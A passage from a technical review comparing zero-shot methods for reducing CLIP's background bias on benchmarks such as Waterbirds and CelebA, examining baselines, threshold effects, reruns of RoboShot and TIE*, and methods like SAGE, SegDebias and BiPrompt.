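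*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) starts lower still, from a worst-group accuracy of 22.4% and an average of 68.8%.

### Why the starting points differ

Part of the difference comes from the prompts. Wu and Cai say they used "A photo of a waterbird", which gave Lu and colleagues 31.9% with ViT-L/14, but the baseline they list is the 45.3% that Chuang and colleagues got with a different sentence. If Wu and Cai's prompt gives about 32%, their method SegDebias, which reaches 71.6%, gains about 40 points rather than 26. Neither *SAGE* nor Gupta and colleagues give the prompts used for their baselines.

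Models with the same backbone name can also differ. Gentile and colleagues used OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, which was trained on different data from OpenAI's and makes the opposite mistake. The next table compares Yang, Nushi and colleagues' results for OpenAI's 336-pixel version with Gandelsman and colleagues' results for what is apparently the same OpenCLIP model. The averages are recalculated from the group accuracies.

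| Accuracy in percent | OpenAI | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 99 | 94.8 |
| Landbird on water | 90 | 47.7 |
| Waterbird on land | 34 | 66.2 |
| Waterbird on water | 56 | 93.1 |
| Average, test weights | 83.5 | 73.1 |
| Average, training weights | 88.4 | 92.3 |

OpenAI's model labels too many birds as landbirds, while OpenCLIP's labels too many as waterbirds. Which model has the better average depends entirely on how the average is weighted. Different weightings probably also explain why the ViT-L/14 averages in the first table cluster near 84% and 88.5%.

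### How much could a shifted threshold achieve?

Because each model favours one class, shifting the threshold alone would help its worst group, and we can estimate by how much. Suppose that the difference between the two class scores has a normal distribution with the same spread in every group, and that we raise every waterbird score by $t$ standard deviations. For OpenAI's model, the two groups that matter then have accuracies of

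$$\Phi(1.28 - t)\ \text{(landbirds on water)}, \qquad \Phi(-0.41 + t)\ \text{(waterbirds on land)}$$

The two accuracies are equal, at about 67%, when $t = 0.85$. The best threshold would nearly double worst-group accuracy from 34%. Finding it requires labelled images, but a text edit can move the threshold in the right direction by chance.

With ViT-L/14, calibrated projection, TIE\*, DIAL and BiPrompt have reported worst-group accuracies between 60% and 69%, so worst-group accuracy alone can't show that they did more than shift the threshold. By the same estimate, the best threshold would lower the test-weighted average to about 79%, which matches TIE\*'s average. BiPrompt raises the average to 88.4%, so it must have done more than shift the threshold.

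For OpenCLIP, the same calculation gives a worst-group accuracy of only 57%, close to the 57.7% that Gandelsman and colleagues got from the best of five random removals. Gentile and colleagues' method, SITH, reaches 70.6%, which is too high for a threshold to explain.

The size of a gain is a poor way to rank methods across papers. BiPrompt gains 27.2 points with ViT-L/14 and SITH gains 22.7, but SITH finishes ten points higher. SITH also starts from a different model, which a threshold would improve less.

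### SAGE: choosing a template for each image

If wording matters this much, one could try to choose it well. *SAGE* does this without changing any embeddings and without knowing the spurious attribute. It takes 80 general prompt templates and, for each image, measures how far apart each template puts the classes:

$$\sigma_j(x) = \max_k\, x \cdot w_k^{\,j} - \min_k\, x \cdot w_k^{\,j}$$

Here $w_k^{\,j}$ is the embedding of class $k$ in template $j$. SAGE then classifies the image with the template that has the highest $\sigma_j$.

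With two classes, this rule has a simple form. Let $m_j$ be the waterbird score minus the landbird score under template $j$. SAGE follows the template with the largest $|m_j|$, so it answers "waterbird" exactly when

$$\max_j m_j + \min_j m_j > 0$$

Averaging over templates, as is usual, uses the mean of the $m_j$ instead. If three templates give 0.05, −0.02 and −0.04, the mean is slightly negative and the prediction is "landbird", but SAGE follows the first template and predicts "waterbird".

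It isn't obvious why the most decisive template should be the least biased. *SAGE* argues that a prompt affected by the background gives the two classes similar probabilities. But the proof of its main theorem assumes that a biased model gives the right class a probability near zero, which would be a large separation in favour of the wrong class. Gupta and colleagues make a similar objection to test-time prompt tuning, which adjusts the prompt using the altered copies of a picture on which CLIP is most confident. They point out that a water background can make CLIP confidently wrong, and in their tests the method lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 40.0% to 34.4%.

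The evidence for SAGE is better on CelebA. Templates with a higher separation score had higher worst-group accuracy with all five models tested. The paper shows no such correlation for Waterbirds. SAGE raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 75.3% to 80.6% on average, while a randomly chosen template gave 74.9%. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in percent, including *SAGE*'s reruns of RoboShot and TIE\*. AltCLIP is a version of CLIP with a different text encoder.

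| Model | Unedited | RoboShot | TIE\* | One random template | All 80 templates | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 41.0 | 27.6 | 34.1 | 45.8 | 48.4 | 41.3 |
| ViT-B/32 | 27.5 | 39.3 | 55.8 | 34.2 | 23.5 | 46.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 27.6 | 48.1 | 39.1 | 39.6 | 33.3 | 47.8 |
| ALIGN | 50.0 | 38.3 | 42.2 | 46.6 | 46.1 | 47.0 |
| AltCLIP | 37.2 | 54.2 | 21.0 | 34.1 | 29.6 | 42.6 |
| Average | 36.7 | 41.5 | 38.4 | 40.1 | 36.2 | 44.9 |

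SAGE has the best average but is not the best in any row of the table. Using a random template accounts for 3.4 points of its 8.2-point gain over the unedited models, perhaps because the baseline prompt was poor. With ResNet-50, averaging all 80 templates beats all three debiasing methods.

### Do RoboShot and TIE\* still work when others run them?

*SAGE* also tested CelebA, PACS and VLCS (photographs of five kinds of object from four older datasets), which makes 20 combinations of model and dataset. Worst-group accuracy was lower than the unedited model's in four of them with RoboShot, seven with TIE\* and one with SAGE. The largest drop was from 80.2% to 48.6%, with TIE\* on CelebA using AltCLIP.

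Baselines run by a competing team call for caution, but RoboShot's failures look real. The RoboShot paper reports a similar loss on Waterbirds with ALIGN, and Lu and colleagues saw one with ResNet-50.

The results for TIE\* are less consistent. With ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, Lu and colleagues reported 61.6%, while the rerun reached 39.1%. With ResNet-50, both teams got 34.1%, but because their baselines differed, this was a loss of one point in Lu and colleagues' paper and seven points in *SAGE*.

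### What does the user have to know beforehand?

SAGE needs only the class names. Methods that target a particular attribute need that attribute's name and usually a list of its values. TIE\*, for example, assigns every picture to one of the listed backgrounds. If the list has only land and water, a bird photographed indoors gets the correction for whichever its background resembles more.

CLIP also has to encode the words in the sense the user intends. Chuang and colleagues worded their prompts about race carefully, because the model could interpret "white" or "black" as the colour of the photo. Class names can cause a similar problem. "Landbird" is probably rare in web captions, so its CLIP embedding may be little more than a mix of "bird" and "land". The class name would then itself describe the background, and removing the land direction would remove much of what distinguishes the class.

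Some methods use a language model to fill in what the user doesn't know, so its mistakes become part of the edit. RoboShot uses one to name the spurious features. SITH uses one only to judge which directions relate to backgrounds, so the user still has to say that backgrounds are the problem. To remove unsafe content, Gentile and colleagues gave the language model seven categories, such as violence and self-harm. They deleted the directions it rated as strongly related to these categories and reversed those it rated as moderately related. An unsafe concept outside the seven categories would probably stay in the model.

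A method's settings can also depend on knowledge of the attribute. Chuang and colleagues compared four values of $\lambda$ on Waterbirds and CelebA and chose the one with the best worst-group accuracy on both. *SAGE* compared the best 1, 5, 20, 40 and 80 templates on the same two datasets before choosing a number. Choices like these use group labels, which a zero-shot user doesn't have. The value of $\lambda$ matters little, but the choice of prompts could matter much more, and papers rarely report how many wordings were tried.

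### Changing the picture instead of the embedding

With SegDebias, the user names what CLIP should look at, such as "bird" or "hair", and doesn't have to describe the background. An object detector finds the bird from a text prompt, and a segmentation model outlines it. SegDebias then blanks out the bird and alters the remaining pixels until they favour no class. If $b$ is the picture without the bird, $g$ the image encoder and $\delta$ a change to the background pixels, it minimises

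$$\sum_{i<j}\left[\cos\big(g(b+\delta),\, w_i\big) - \cos\big(g(b+\delta),\, w_j\big)\right]^2$$

(Wu and Cai's formula adds $\delta$ to the embedding, but their next step adds it to the picture.) Finally, the method puts the bird back and classifies the picture. Altering the background takes under 70 milliseconds per picture on average.

The method fits the background to the class prompts, so it may leave the lake visible, and the lake might still be detectable with two new prompts. A background that is neutral on its own may also stop being neutral when the bird is put back, because the encoder processes the two together.

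With ViT-L/14, SegDebias reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.6% on Waterbirds and 81.6% on CelebA, higher than calibrated projection on both. It was less successful with smaller backbones. On Waterbirds with ViT-B/32, it raised worst-group accuracy from 41.5% to 50.2% but lowered average accuracy from 69.1% to 61.1%. Both averages are below the 78% that always answering "landbird" would score on the test images.

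BiPrompt also separates the object from its surroundings, using a heat map of the model's evidence or, on Waterbirds, a segmentation model. For each picture it takes a few training steps that are meant to make CLIP's prediction for the full picture match its prediction for the object alone and differ from its prediction for the background. But the published loss subtracts the similarity between the predictions for the background and the full picture, so minimising it would make those two predictions more alike.

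BiPrompt's other half moves each class embedding towards the average of all of them:

$$\hat{w}_k = \alpha\, w_k + (1-\alpha)\,\bar{w}$$

With two classes, this can't change any prediction if $\alpha$ is positive. It multiplies the difference between the class vectors by $\alpha$, and the new vectors have equal lengths, so rescaling them doesn't favour either class. Any gain on Waterbirds must come from the other parts of the method.

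Most of the gain seems to come from SEraser, the earlier method that BiPrompt extends. SEraser adjusts the prompt until CLIP's predictions for the background are as uncertain as possible. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. CamelDeer and SpiderCrab are two other datasets with simulated background correlations. Masking means blanking out the background.

| Dataset and backbone | Unedited | Masking | SEraser | BiPrompt |
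|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | 40.0 | 51.5 | 65.3 | 66.6 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 32.9 | 40.8 | 58.9 | 60.1 |
| CamelDeer, ViT-B/32 | 66.4 | 87.2 | 91.6 | 92.8 |
| SpiderCrab, ViT-B/32 | 42.0 | 90.4 | 94.7 | 95.4 |

### Is the background really the problem?

Masking the background nearly solves SpiderCrab but helps much less on Waterbirds, which suggests that the background is not the only cause of CLIP's errors. Wu and Cai found the same with ViT-L/14, where keeping only the bird gave a worst-group accuracy of 56.5% and an average of 88.9%. Without backgrounds, CLIP should be about equally accurate on both groups of waterbirds, which would mean it recognised about 57% of waterbirds and 98% of landbirds. That gap points to a bias towards one class rather than reliance on the background. The blank area may itself favour "landbird", which would explain why SegDebias does 15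 points better with a background adjusted to be neutral.

Other features of Waterbirds make it an easy benchmark for demonstrating an edit. It has only two classes, so a shift in the decision threshold can look like a gain in robustness, and researchers already know its one spurious attribute. The pasted birds are also probably easier to segment than birds half hidden by reeds or water.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, in *Concept Regions Matter*, argue more generally that accuracy confuses reliance on the background with difficulty in telling similar classes apart. Their method groups the patches of a picture into clusters with similar embeddings. It then blocks attention to one cluster at a time and records how much the image's similarity to a class prompt falls. If the similarity falls by $\Delta s_k$ without cluster $k$, the cluster's importance is

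$$\frac{\Delta s_k}{\sum_j \Delta s_j}$$

They count an error as background-driven if the important clusters mostly overlap the background. For the other errors, they use GPT-4o to judge whether the predicted class looks like the true one.

They applied this to CounterAnimals, a benchmark that divides animal photographs into an easy set and a hard set with less typical backgrounds. CLIP's ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set, but 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors were due to the background. These errors make up 2.0% and 3.4% of all pictures in the two sets, so the background accounts for 1.4 points of the 14.5-percentage-point difference in error rate. Across both sets, about 60% of the errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

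This probably underestimates the effect of the background, because the method explains the similarity to the predicted class, not the difference between two classes. For a duck in a forest, most of the similarity to "landbird" may come from the duck, since it is a bird. The forest may add little to that similarity but still be enough to change the prediction from "waterbird" to "landbird". The method would then attribute the error to the object.

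Agarwal and colleagues' own dataset, COVAR, gives a reason to suspect this. They used an image generator to place objects from each of 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings, and accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points. But with their method, they attributed only 15.6% of the errors to the background, or about 7.5% of all pictures. Either the generator also altered the objects, or the method misses many cases where the background changed the answer.

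COVAR also varies the size, position and angle of the object, none of which Waterbirds tests separately. Size had the largest effect. Rescaling the objects lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy from 52.2% to 25.0% and raised the share of errors driven by the background to 33.9%. An edit that works on a benchmark's large, centred birds may therefore work less well on distant birds that appear small in the image.
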